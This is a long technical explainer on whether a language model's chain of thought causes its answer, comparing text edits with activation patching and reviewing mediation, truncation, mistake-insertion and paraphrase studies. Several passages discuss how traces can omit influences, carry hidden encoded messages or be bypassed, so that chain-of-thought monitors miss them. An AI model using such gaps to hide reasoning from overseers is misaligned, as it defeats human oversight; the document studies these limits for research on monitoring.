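# Editing Reasoning Text and Patching Activations as Tests of Whether Chain-of-Thought Causes the Answer

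## Reasoning text, hidden states and the two ways to intervene

Language models answer many multi-step questions better when they first write out their reasoning. Researchers call the text between the question and the answer a chain of thought, or a reasoning trace, and developers now train some models, known as reasoning models, to produce a long trace before they answer. A trace may not record how the model arrived at its answer, though it usually looks as if it does. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that a trace does not necessarily cause the answer just because the model writes it first. People can also write down steps that did not produce their answer. In an example from *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026), someone who has to show the working for 4 + 7 may recall the sum from memory and only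 then write down steps to justify it.

Two kinds of experiment test whether a model's reasoning trace causes its answer. In a text edit, researchers change the words of the trace and let the model continue reasoning or answer from the new text. In activation patching, they keep the words and overwrite some of the numbers the model computes while processing them. The results bear on the recommendation in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) to invest in automated monitors that read a model's trace and flag signs of intended misbehavior. Such monitors will miss whatever the model computes without writing it down.

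### How a model produces a trace

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words, fragments of words, or short runs of digits. The model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The sampling program picks one and appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. This loop produces both the trace and the answer.

Inside the model, each token position has its own list of numbers, a vector, which passes through a stack of layers. The vector at one position after one layer is a hidden state. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights the company published in August 2025, has 24 layers according to the review *LLMs4All* (2025), and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the length of its hidden states as 2,880 numbers. Each layer adds something to the vector it receives. In the notation of *A Practical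 Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024):

$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$, $f_i^l$ is the output of a small network that works on position $i$ alone, and $a_i^l$ is the output of attention. Attention compares position $i$ with the earlier ones and adds a weighted mix of what their states contain. When attention at one token draws on the state of another, researchers say that the first token "reads" the second.

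A token can draw on the tokens before it but not on those after it, so only the last position has access to the whole input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) explains. For the same reason, nothing the model writes later can change the states at earlier positions. By the time the model writes its answer, attention can draw on the question and every token of the trace. In gpt-oss-20b, however, every other layer restricts attention to a window of 128 tokens, so a token far into a long trace can attend to the question only in the other layers.

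Information also moves only upward through the layers. A state at layer 20 can influence layers 21 to 24, at its own position and at later ones, but it cannot directly influence layer 5 at any position. Information can return to the lower layers only if the model writes a token, which enters at the bottom of the stack on the next pass. Korbak and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to go through the trace, which then serves as working memory. This conclusion does not apply to short problems, because a model that can add two numbers within its 24 layers does not need written steps, though it may write them anyway.

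### One sum, edited and patched

Kang and colleagues chose three-digit addition because it falls in this uncertain middle, where the model may or may not need its written steps. They asked gpt-oss-20b for 204 + 443, with an instruction to add stepwise. After repeating the question and the instruction, the model writes:

> 204 + 400 = 604, 604 + 40 = 644, 644 + 3 = 647

It then gives 647 as its answer. For the experiments they built 256 traces on this fixed pattern, which differ only in their numbers.

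A text edit on this trace changes 604 to 704. The experimenter keeps the text up to "204 + 400 = 704", discards the rest and lets the model continue. If the model uses the altered step, it should write 704 + 40 = 744 and 744 + 3 = 747. The number 747 is the counterfactual answer, the one that would follow if the altered step were true and the model used it. If the model still answers 647, it did not get that answer from the altered step. It may have answered directly from the question, which contains both numbers, or recalculated the faulty step. An answer of 650 would show only that the edit disrupted the model's output. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, therefore count an intervention as successful only if the output becomes the counterfactual answer, a rule known as flip-to-target.

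Even this small edit requires choosing which occurrences of 604 to change, because the trace contains it twice, as the result of the first sum and as the start of the second. Changing only the second occurrence produces "204 + 400 = 604, 704 + 40", an inconsistent trace from which the model could use either number.

The matching patch needs two runs. In the source run, the model gets a different question, 204 + 543, and correctly writes 204 + 500 = 704. The experimenter saves the hidden state at "704" after a layer, say layer 12. The target run uses the original question and trace. The experimenter replaces the hidden state after layer 12 at "604" with the saved one and lets the run continue. The text still contains 604. If later tokens take the value of this step from that hidden state, the result should again be 747.

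Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the general procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching* and call the target run the "destination". Their example copies states from a run on "The Louvre is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" and measures how far the prediction moves from Rome toward Paris. The method isolates whatever differs between the two prompts and holds constant what they share, such as language and sentence form.

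The information a patch carries therefore depends on the source run. By layer 12, the state at "704" already depends on earlier text in that run, including the question 204 + 543, whose correct sum is also 747. If the model had already computed that total and stored it at this position, the patch would transfer it, and the output would become 747 even if the model did not use 704 as a step. A source run on 204 + 521 would separate the two cases. It also passes through 704, but its total is 725, so an output of 747 would suggest that the model used the step, while 725 would suggest that it used the stored total. A text edit avoids this problem because the model computes the state at "704" from the original question.

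### What changes at each layer

The edit and the patch both put 704 where 604 was, but they reach different parts of the network.

After the text edit, the vector that enters layer 1 at that position is the one for "704". All 24 layers at the position compute from this vector instead of the one for "604", and every later token, at every layer, uses states computed from it. The surrounding text still supports the old value, because the question asks for 204 + 443 and the trace has just set out to add 204 and 400. The edit therefore creates a visible arithmetic error, which could affect the states computed at "704".

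After the patch at layer 12, the states at that position below layer 12 still come from "604", while those from layer 12 upward come from "704". Attention in each layer uses the output of the layer below, so layers 1 to 12 of each later token read the old states, and layers 13 to 24 read the new ones. Heimersheim and Nanda note that an ordinary patch affects every component downstream of it, which here means the upper half of the network at this position and all later ones. The copied state comes from a run in which 704 was the right result, so it holds no sign of an error at that point. Any clash with the question can show up only when upper layers combine the copied state with other information.

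How much patching an activation differs from editing the text depends on the layer. At the lowest layer the two are nearly the same, because replacing the vector that enters layer 1 amounts to replacing the token. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane caution that their patches at early layers come close to a token swap, and they use a higher layer for their main result. Layer 24 is the last layer, so overwriting a state there can change the prediction of the very next token, but the new state isn't available to later tokens. Between these extremes, a patch may fail because information about "604" had already passed to later tokens at lower layers. A patch that has no effect at layer 22 is therefore weak evidence that the model ignored the step, since the same patch at layer 8 might change the answer.

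### Four questions under one name

Most of these experiments are described as tests of faithfulness, a term that covers at least four different questions. Lanham and colleagues use Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, in which a faithful explanation "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". This definition sets a goal but doesn't specify what to measure. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that the term has several valid definitions, and the literature survey in *Lie to Me* (2026) cites Parcalabescu and Frank's finding that different measures of faithfulness give different results on the same data.

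**Does the answer depend on the trace at all?** If it does not, the model has bypassed the trace, computing the answer without using what it wrote. The usual suspicion is that the reasoning is post-hoc, written after the answer was in effect settled. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) discusses this question under the term "necessity" and stresses that settling it requires disturbing the trace and observing the answer, not just reading transcripts. But an unchanged answer does not prove that the model bypassed the trace. A model that still answers 647 after an experimenter deletes its trace can do without the trace, but it may have used the trace when it had one.

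**Does the answer depend on what a given step states?** A model could need the trace as a whole but not this step, or it could benefit from the extra tokens regardless of their content. Barez, Wu and colleagues propose in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that an assertion was irrelevant if negating it leaves the answer unchanged. A correct trace is weak evidence that the answer depends on its steps. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) contrasts two definitions of faithful reasoning. One checks whether the model's steps agree with the true ones, and a stronger one alters a middle step and checks whether the next step follows the alteration. The trace for 204 + 443 passes the first check because all its sums are right, but it would also pass if the model had known 647 from the start. Changing 604 to 704 in that trace is a check of the second kind.

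**Does the trace leave out other causes?** Barez and colleagues describe another addition case, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku solved 36 + 59 by combining stored patterns for sums of roughly that size with features that calculate. When researchers asked how it had reached the answer, its explanation described adding digit by digit and carrying, but didn't mention the stored patterns. An edit at 604 cannot uncover such an omission, because a flip to 747 shows that the step matters without identifying other causes.

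Researchers disagree over whether a faithful trace can omit steps that shaped the answer. Under the informal definitions of Kang and colleagues, a trace is faithful if every step in it is causal. Barez and colleagues disagree, because steps that the model never wrote down may also have shaped the answer. Their position is closer to the common use of "faithful", and it matters for monitoring because a trace can contain only causal steps and still omit the one that an overseer most needs to see. They do not require a complete transcript of the computation, though. A later version of their paper, *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), divides faithfulness into causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness, and allows that a trace with no one-to-one mapping to the internal computation can still be informative.

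Patching activations one layer at a time can show where in the network the model reads the trace, which a text edit cannot do because it changes the input and so alters every layer at once. Someone who only wants to know whether to trust a trace may have little use for this information, but it becomes important when an edit and a patch of the same step give different results.

### Who can run which test

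To edit reasoning text, an experimenter only needs to be able to give the model a partial trace. In a typical procedure, described in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), the experimenters insert the marker that opens the model's reasoning, add a sentence of their own, and let the model continue as if it had generated that sentence. Patching requires the weights, the learned numbers that define the model, because the experimenter has to run the network, stop at a chosen layer and change the activations there. Barez and colleagues classify text editing and patching as black-box and white-box methods, respectively. Researchers can patch gpt-oss-20b, for example, because its weights are public, and the model runs on a machine with 16 GB of memory. If a company offers a model only as a service, outside researchers cannot patch it, and they can edit its reasoning only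 if the service accepts a partial trace.

Patching also works on a narrower range of text, because the saved states have to line up with the tokens they replace. "604" and "704" line up one to one. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane built their puzzles from invented names of at most three tokens, and when two names still differed in length, the alignment cut off part of the longer one. Patching is therefore better suited to arithmetic and lookup puzzles than to ordinary prose, where a reworded step rarely has the same number of tokens as the original.

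## What each test estimates: direct, indirect and interacting effects

A question shapes the trace, which the model may use when it answers, but the model can also attend directly to the question while it writes the answer. Causal mediation analysis is a statistical method for dividing an effect between such routes. Here the question is the cause, the trace is the mediator and the answer is the outcome. The indirect effect is the part of the question's influence on the answer that passes through the trace, and the direct effect is the rest.

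If the direct and indirect effects add up, as they do in a linear model, a researcher can separate them by holding the mediator at any fixed value, measuring the direct effect and subtracting it from the total. If the mediator's influence depends on the cause, however, the result changes with the value the researcher picks. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, proposed definitions that also work for nonlinear systems. They give the mediator the value it would have taken under a different cause, such as the trace the model would have written for another question. A patient cannot take a drug and also have the blood pressure they would have had without it, so medical researchers have to infer the outcome of that combination. With a language model, an experimenter can test the combination directly by pasting one question's trace under another question and running the model.

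In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) credit Vig and colleagues with proposing in 2020 to use the method to find neurons and attention heads that mediate gender bias in language models. The mediator in that work was a part of the network, whereas Paul and colleagues used the reasoning trace as the mediator. Patching and text editing therefore fit the same scheme, but differ in what the experimenter treats as the mediator.

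### Four invented probabilities

Take the sum 204 + 443 again and call this question $q$. The model's trace for it, $t$, ends at 647. A second question, $q'$, is the same sum with a digit missing, 204 + 4?3. The model has to guess the digit. Suppose it guesses 1 and writes a trace, $t'$, that ends at 617. An experimenter can combine either question with either trace and record $P(\text{question}, \text{trace})$, the probability that the model answers 647. These numbers are made up for illustration:

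| | Trace $t$ (ends at 647) | Trace $t'$ (ends at 617) |
|---|---|---|
| Question $q$: 204 + 443 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Question $q'$: 204 + 4?3 | 0.70 | 0.05 |

The total effect of changing the question, and letting the trace change with it, is

$$P(q,t) - P(q',t') = 0.95 - 0.05 = 0.90$$

The indirect effect has two values, depending on which question stays in place while the trace changes:

$$\text{loss} = P(q,t) - P(q,t') = 0.95 - 0.80 = 0.15$$

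$$\text{gain} = P(q',t) - P(q',t') = 0.70 - 0.05 = 0.65$$

Replacing the trace while keeping the complete question hardly changes the answer. When the good trace is instead supplied to a run with the incomplete question, it accounts for most of the answer. Both results are correct because the model can usually take the missing digit from either the complete question or the good trace.

The direct effect splits in the same way. Changing the question while keeping trace $t$ costs 0.25, and restoring the complete question above trace $t'$ gains 0.75. Each indirect effect adds up to the total only with the direct effect from the opposite corner of the table, because 0.15 + 0.75 and 0.65 + 0.25 both make 0.90. The two losses add up to only 0.40 and the two gains to 1.40. Both sums miss by 0.50, which is the size of the interaction:

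$$P(q,t) - P(q,t') - P(q',t) + P(q',t') = -0.50$$

A negative interaction means that the question and the trace can at least partly substitute for each other. If the interaction is zero, the loss and the gain are equal, so an experimenter can measure either one.

The interaction can also be positive. Suppose the trace identifies which rule applies to a puzzle, but the numbers needed to apply it appear only in the question. The model might answer correctly with probability 0.95 when both the question and the trace are right, 0.10 when only one is right, and 0.05 when neither is. Replacing the right trace then lowers the probability of a correct answer by 0.85, while supplying it to a run with the wrong question raises that probability by only 0.05. These numbers are invented too, but the two cases show that either test, loss or transfer, can show the larger effect.

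The loss test measures how necessary the trace is given the question, and the gain test measures how sufficient it is without the right question. A small loss doesn't show that the model didn't use the trace in the undisturbed run.

The choice of the second question also affects the numbers. If $q'$ were a complete sum such as 204 + 543, the question and the pasted trace would imply different answers in both mixed runs. A model that gave the question's answer with probability 0.80 in one mixed run would presumably do about the same in the other, which leaves at most 0.20 for the trace's answer. Many real experiments use pairs of this kind, so they measure which source the model follows when the two conflict. They can miss that the trace would have been enough to produce its answer if the question had not implied a different one.

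### Which quantity each design measures

| Design | What the experimenter compares | Quantity | Value in the first example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text edit with the question intact | $(q,t)$ with $(q,t')$ | Loss through the trace | 0.15 |
| Patch that removes trace states | The same, with states replaced instead of words | Loss through the trace positions | 0.15 if the states carry only what the words do |
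| Patch that transfers trace states | $(q',t)$ with $(q',t')$ | Gain through the trace positions | 0.65 on the same condition |
| Edit or patch with a known counterfactual answer | $(q,t)$ with $(q,t^*)$, scored on the answer that $t^*$ implies | Gain for a different answer | Not fixed by the four numbers |

The CoT Mediation Index, a score based on replacing hidden states at trace positions, measures a loss, while experiments that copy reasoning states into a run without reasoning measure a gain.

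The last design in the table uses flip-to-target scoring, so its outcome is the probability of the counterfactual answer, such as 747 after the edit from 604 to 704. This is a demanding test of sufficiency because the altered step must produce its own answer while the question still supports the old one. A failure is therefore hard to interpret. The model might not follow the altered step when the question strongly supports the old answer, even though it would have followed the same step if the question had been incomplete.

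Hidden states may not meet the table's condition that they carry only the information in the words. States at trace positions can also contain information from the question, such as the stored total in the patch from 204 + 543.

### Experiments that start from the intact run

Paul and colleagues measured both effects as losses of accuracy. They had GPT-4 alter each question and discarded bad alterations by hand. For instance, a question about whether the god Poseidon is similar to Vulcan became one about whether he is similar to Neptune. To measure the indirect effect, they kept the original question and inserted the trace written for the altered one. To measure the direct effect, they altered the question and kept the original trace. On the invented model above, this procedure would give losses of 15 and 25 points and would not detect the 65-point gain.

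Paul and colleagues applied it to twelve models on commonsense questions (StrategyQA), grade-school math problems (GSM8K) and a causal-understanding task. On the math problems, ChatGPT had an indirect effect of 56.3 points and a direct effect of 1.0. For GPT-4 the figures were 21.0 and 30.0. They found in GPT-4's outputs that it treated the altered steps as incorrect and wrote correct ones. A model that corrects a bad trace loses little accuracy, whether or not it relies on good traces. For GPT-4 on this task, a test based on lost accuracy therefore cannot support their conclusion that models do not reliably use their intermediate steps. The order reversed on StrategyQA, where GPT-4's indirect effect was 40.0 points and ChatGPT's was 15.3.

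Which model wrote the trace could also matter. Paul and colleagues call an effect "natural" when the model is given its own traces and "controlled" when it is given GPT-4's, which is narrower than Pearl's use of the terms. On StrategyQA, ChatGPT's indirect effect was 15.3 points with its own traces and 2.6 with GPT-4's. On the math problems, the two figures were nearly equal, at 56.3 and 57.8.

They also report that the indirect effect shrinks as problems need more steps. For LLaMA-3-70B it fell from 66.9 points at two steps to 37.5 at six and zero at seven, which they interpret as a sign that longer reasoning is less faithful. This is surprising, since a model should be least able to solve long problems without writing out its reasoning. Part of the drop may come from the measure itself, because a model can't lose more accuracy than it had, and it presumably had less on the longer problems.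 Paul and colleagues give a similar explanation for the weak effects on the causal-understanding task, where some models did little better than chance.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, used significance tests to decide which influences exist at all. They replaced the trace either with a correct one or with one containing random errors, and they separately disturbed the instruction by rewording it or by adding a sentence that suggests a wrong answer. For each of 24 pairs of model and task, they then assigned one of four causal structures:

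| Structure | What influences the answer | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | The trace only | 4 |
| Common cause | The instruction only | 5 |
| Full connection | Both | 10 |
| Isolation | Neither | 5 |

GPT-3.5 shows the clearest contrast between the two tasks. On GSM8K, its accuracy was 0.742 with its own traces, 1.000 with correct traces and 0.018 with traces whose digits were scrambled, while suggesting a wrong answer had no significant effect. Bao and colleagues classify this as a causal chain. When the model added six- and nine-digit numbers, its accuracy stayed between 0.76 and 0.78 however they changed the trace, but suggesting a wrong answer cut it to 0.228. They classify this as a common cause and describe the model as explaining an answer instead of reasoning toward it.

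The addition result is stronger evidence than a loss test alone would give. GPT-3.5 did not need the digit-by-digit trace, and a correct trace apparently did not help either, even though the model got more than a fifth of the sums wrong and so had room to improve.

Bao and colleagues say that their classification is not strict, and an effect that misses statistical significance need not be zero. Their "instruction" also differs from the question in Paul and colleagues' experiments. Bao and colleagues hold the problem constant and change its wording, the task description or the added suggestion. So even when they label a result a causal chain, the model may also take numbers directly from the question. The drop to 0.018 on GSM8K is evidence against much of this, because the model still had the question and the answers were still wrong.

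Both studies found that post-training can weaken the trace's effect on the answer. In Bao and colleagues' tests of Mistral-7B, the average effect fell from 0.204 in the base model to 0.179 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.138 after preference training. Paul and colleagues measured an indirect effect of 27.5 points on GSM8K for LLaMA-2-7B and 1.4 for its chat version. The chat models may use their traces less, or they may contradict bad traces more often, and a loss test gives a low score in both cases.

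### Removing a trace and contradicting it

So far, "changing the trace" has covered two different operations. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran both on the same models in *CASE*, a paper about training models to answer from their traces. One score measures whether the answer changes when dots replace the trace. The other, a controlled indirect effect adapted from Paul and colleagues, comes from inserting a trace that supports a different answer. Both scores range from 0 to 1.

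For the untrained Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, the dots score was 0.042 and the indirect effect was 0.962. The model almost never needed a trace to reach its answer, but it nearly always responded to a trace that contradicted that answer. Neither test involves patching, and the scores differ because the tests measure different things. With dots in place of the trace, the model can get an answer only from the question, whereas a contrary trace gives it a second, conflicting source, which it usually follows.

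The order reversed for Qwen3-8B on StrategyQA, where the model scored 0.926 with dots and 0.628 with a contrary trace. The questions are yes/no, so a model that only guessed after losing its trace should change its answer about half the time. The 0.926 score suggests that the dots also disturbed the output in some other way, perhaps by pushing the model toward one reply.

Wang and colleagues also intervened inside the network by blocking attention from the answer tokens to the question while the model wrote its answer. This closed the direct route from question to answer, though the answer options stayed visible in multiple-choice tasks. In Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Easy, blocking attention without their additional training raised the dots score from 0.042 to 0.610. Accuracy with the normal trace rose from 92.2 to 93.4 percent. The model's ability to answer without a trace therefore depended largely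 on direct access to the question, and the trace positions held enough information for it to answer when that access was blocked.

The words of the trace may still not have contained enough information for the answer, because the model formed the states at those positions while it could attend to the question. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this by separating the visible trace from the states computed over it, and they count question information stored in those states as mediated by the trace. They also tried deleting the question and having the model answer from the text of the trace alone. Blocking attention gave better accuracy and faithfulness scores than this did. The hidden states may carry useful information that the text lacks, although a prompt without a question is also unusual input, which could explain some of the difference. Effects that pass through the states can make a trace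 look more useful for monitoring than it is, since an overseer sees only the text.

### Hints that act through a trace without appearing in it

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used mediation analysis against a common test of faithfulness. In that test, researchers add a hint to the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors option B, and call the trace unfaithful if the model switches to B without mentioning the hint. Zaman and Srivastava asked how much of the hint's influence nevertheless passes through such a silent trace. With $x$ and $x_h$ for the question without and with the hint, $c$ and $c_h$ for the traces the model writes in each case, and $p_h$ for the probability of the hinted answer, they computed

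$$\text{direct} = \mathbb{E}[\,p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\,]$$

$$\text{indirect} = \mathbb{E}[\,p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\,]$$

Both quantities measure how much the hinted answer gains relative to the run without the hint. The indirect one is more similar to Paul and colleagues' measure than it seems, because both keep the original question and insert a trace written for an altered one. Paul and colleagues record how much the original answer loses, while Zaman and Srivastava record how much the hinted answer gains. With two possible answers, the loss equals the gain. With four, a bad trace can push the model to an option that neither question supports, so the original answer loses but the hinted answer doesn't gain.

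With the professor hint, the indirect effect was significantly different from zero for all three small models on all three datasets. A metadata hint that states the answer outright worked mostly by the direct route, while a subtler hint, in which black squares mark the favored option, worked mostly through the trace. In a smaller follow-up with Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-3-32B, several indirect effects were again positive, but under the metadata hint Qwen's were negative on both datasets, meaning that the trace Qwen wrote after seeing the hint made the hinted answer less likely when pasted under the question without the hint. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that traces may play a suppressive role in reasoning models.

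These results count against the claim that silent traces have no effect on the answer, but they don't establish that the stated reasons produced it. Traces sometimes state an answer before they end, and a model that simply copied that answer would also show an indirect effect. The model that sorted the traces caught only 31 percent of the mentions of a hint, so some traces classed as silent may have mentioned it. Zaman and Srivastava repeated two of their other tests on traces with no hint words, and those findings held. In the published abstract, they claim only that missing hint words don't prove a trace unfaithful, not that all traces are faithful.

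### Whether the causal chain is the right standard

Wang and colleagues define a faithful trace by the causal chain from question to trace to answer. Once the trace $x$ is given, the question $z$ should make no further difference to the answer $y$:

$$p(y \mid z, x) = p(y \mid x)$$

The blogger nostalgebraist had already objected to this standard in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024). The post argues that people want to know whether the trace reflects the model's actual reasoning, and that meeting the standard is neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

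A trace can be accurate without causing the answer. A model might solve an easy problem before writing anything, then report the solution in both the trace and the answer. Bao and colleagues found this common-cause structure for GPT-3.5 on addition, but their data also show that it doesn't guarantee an accurate trace. About 65 percent of the incorrect traces in that task came with a correct answer, and a trace with wrong steps can't be an accurate account of how the model reached the right sum. Anyone who applies this argument to a particular model still has to show that the trace is accurate.

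To support the claim that the chain is not sufficient, nostalgebraist imagines a trace that openly gives one reason but encodes a hidden message based on another. The answer would depend only on the trace, but no reader could see why. The hint experiments offer a more ordinary example. If a professor's opinion leads a model to write a one-sided argument and the model answers from it, the chain is intact, but the trace omits the opinion that swayed the answer.

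The objection also questions whether the chain is even desirable. nostalgebraist compares an inserted mistake to a machine that takes over a person's voice and makes them say that people in France speak Italian. When the machine switches off, the person can finish the sentence about Paris with "Italian", which is consistent, or with "French", which is true. The experimenter would score "French" as unfaithful. GPT-4 did much the same when it corrected the altered steps in the math problems, and few users would want it to stop. This independence is a drawback for monitoring, though, because a model that can ignore a bad trace might also ignore a harmless-looking one.

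The objection does not invalidate the mediation estimates, which measure how much the answer depends on the trace. Paul and colleagues concede that their measure does not evaluate the model's real internal reasoning process, which is what nostalgebraist wants to know about.

### Steering an answer the model already holds

An experiment on Gemma-2 9B, a small Google model, looked for an answer computed before the reasoning trace. The researchers first trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read hidden states, on the last token before the trace. On three of four tasks with two possible answers, the probes predicted the model's final answer with a score above 0.9 at some layer, where 0.5 is chance. On the fourth, logical deduction, they did not reach that level.

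Reasoning is post-hoc in the causal sense the researchers used only if the early answer also influences the final one, so the prediction alone does not show that reasoning is post-hoc. A student may recognize the solution to an exam problem at once but still work through the steps and copy the result from the last line. A probe would find the early answer in that case too.

The researchers therefore intervened by steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden states to push them in a chosen direction:

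$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \alpha w_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the hidden state at layer $i$, $w_i$ is the direction the probe learned for "yes", and $\alpha$ sets the strength and the sign. Stronger pushes against the model's original, correct answer flipped it more often. GPT-4 sorted 69 responses to questions about whether a sentence on sports was plausible. In 34 of them, the trace contained true facts that the answer contradicted. In one, the steered model wrote that Wayne Rooney is a soccer player and that touchdowns belong to American football, then called it plausible that he threw a touchdown. In another 31, the model invented a fact to fit the new answer, for example that bicycle kicks are common in basketball.

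The first pattern looks like a direct effect, because the answer changed and the trace did not support the change. The second looks like an indirect effect, because steering changed the trace, which then led to the answer. Steering might also have corrupted the model's representations of sports, in which case the model reasoned properly from false premises. That is less likely when the steering was toward "plausible", since the model then had to invent a false premise that matched the player to the right sport.

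The 34 contradictory responses have a more basic problem as evidence that an early answer bypassed the trace. The researchers added the vector on every pass through the network, including those that produced the trace and the final answer. A push toward "yes" at the last token could therefore yield a "yes" even if there were no early answer. To isolate the direct route, an experimenter would steer only the states at the question, keep the text of the trace fixed, and prevent the change from reaching the answer through the states at trace positions.

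## Text edits: truncation, mistakes, paraphrase and filler

Many later experiments on reasoning text adapt four edits that Lanham and colleagues tried in 2023. Each edit tests for one way a trace could misrepresent how the model reached its answer. They did not claim that a trace that passes all four tests is faithful, because it might be unfaithful in a way they had not thought of.

They used a 175-billion-parameter chat model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They sampled 100 traces per question and split each trace into sentences. The average trace had four sentences, far fewer than the traces of current reasoning models.

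### Cutting the trace short

In the early-answering test, experimenters cut the trace after each sentence in turn, ask the model for an immediate answer, and record how often it matches the answer given after the complete trace. The test is used to detect post-hoc reasoning. If the model already gives its final answer after one sentence out of four, the other three did not change it.

Plotting the share of matching answers against the share of the trace that the model saw gives a curve that ends at 100 percent. The score is the area over this curve, or AOC:

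$$\text{AOC} = \sum_n w_n \left(1 - \int_0^1 m_n(x)\,dx\right)$$

Here $m_n(x)$ is the share of matching answers when the model sees a fraction $x$ of a trace with $n$ sentences, and $w_n$ is the share of traces with $n$ sentences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that answers match 40, 50, 60, 80 and 100 percent of the time after zero to four sentences. Connecting these points with straight lines gives an area of 0.65 under the curve, so the AOC is 0.35. A score near zero means the answer stays the same wherever the trace is cut.

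| Task | Accuracy without trace (%) | Accuracy with trace (%) | AOC, early answering | AOC, adding mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 28 | 43 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42 | 43 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68 | 71 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 71 | 66 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 59 | 63 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
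| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 82 | 84 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 88 | 90 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96 | 96 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The trace changed the answer more than 60 percent of the time on AQuA and less than 10 percent on the three science sets. Lanham and colleagues were surprised that this rate had little to do with how much the trace improved accuracy. LogiQA, for example, had the second-highest rate, but traces raised accuracy there by only one point.

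The scores follow accuracy *without* a trace much more closely, falling as that accuracy rises, with only TruthfulQA slightly out of order. On ARC Easy the model is right 96 percent of the time before it writes anything, so there are few answers left for a trace to change. Early answering is a loss test, so a score of 0.02 shows only that the model could answer these questions without the trace.

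Researchers still use the score but don't always define it the same way. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) uses the AOC from Lanham and colleagues but measures accuracy at each cut instead of agreement with the final answer. A model that gives the same wrong answer at every cut would score zero under the original definition, but under the accuracy-based one it would look as if it needed its whole trace.

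### Inserting a mistake

The second test also looks for post-hoc reasoning. A separate model without chat training writes a false version of one sentence in the trace. The experimenters keep the trace before that sentence, add the false version, and have the original model finish the reasoning and answer.

In one AQuA problem, 30 percent of a population own a television and 24 percent of those own at least four. The original trace multiplies the two percentages to get 7.2 percent. After an edit changed 24 to 20, the model calculated 6 percent. That was not among the options, so it chose 4.67 percent. Lanham and colleagues cite this as a case of the model picking the closest option, but 7.2 is closer to 6 than 4.67 is. If the model had picked the closest option, it would have returned to its original answer, and the test would have counted the mistake as ignored even though the model had carried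 it through the calculation.

The scores for inserted mistakes rank the tasks in almost the same order as early answering does, from 0.52 on AQuA to 0.07 on ARC Easy. But the two tests' scores are hard to compare, because truncation forces the model to answer at once, while after an inserted mistake the model keeps writing and can correct the error before it answers.

The mistake test has the higher score on all eight tasks, even though repair should lower it. One likely reason is that a false sentence can push the model toward a wrong answer, while a missing sentence only removes support. Another is that the model samples a new ending, which can change the answer even when the text before it contains no mistake. To measure the effect of the mistake alone, an experimenter would also have to sample new endings after the unaltered sentence. The model also probably would not have written the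 false sentence itself. Researchers address this problem by resampling, which means letting the model rewrite the step.

*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) measures how well such tests agree with faithfulness labels for individual traces, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match and about 0 is chance. On AQuA, adding mistakes scored 54.0 for Llama-3.1-8B and 10.7 for Qwen2.5-7B. Early answering scored 33.7 for the same Llama model and −5.4 for GPT-4o. A test that separates faithful from unfaithful traces reasonably well in one model may therefore be nearly useless in another.

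### Rewording the trace, and changing the model

A trace could also affect the answer through a code that human readers miss, such as a pattern in its punctuation or word choice. To test for this, Lanham and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the opening sentences of traces without seeing the question, then had the original model continue from the paraphrase. Accuracy stayed close to its usual level on almost every task, which suggests that the traces' usefulness did not depend on their exact phrasing.

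They did not paraphrase whole traces because the model almost always states its answer near the end, and a paraphrase would have kept that answer. The test therefore can't rule out that the model encoded information in the wording of the remaining sentences, which it wrote itself. This limitation is small when only the last sentence is original and larger when most of the trace is.

They also compared models of different sizes by how often the answer with a complete trace differed from the answer with no trace, a measure that takes less compute. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On six tasks it also changed its answer more often than the smaller models, which gained little accuracy from traces. On sums of 2 to 16 numbers, whose difficulty the experimenters could set, larger models changed their answers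 less often, and each model changed its answers less often on easier sums.

Lanham and colleagues concluded that larger and more capable models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks. But they measured how often a model needs its trace, and a more capable model can answer more questions without one. The result may therefore reflect how difficult a question is for a given model. Later experiments varied difficulty more directly.

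### What the model writes after a mistake

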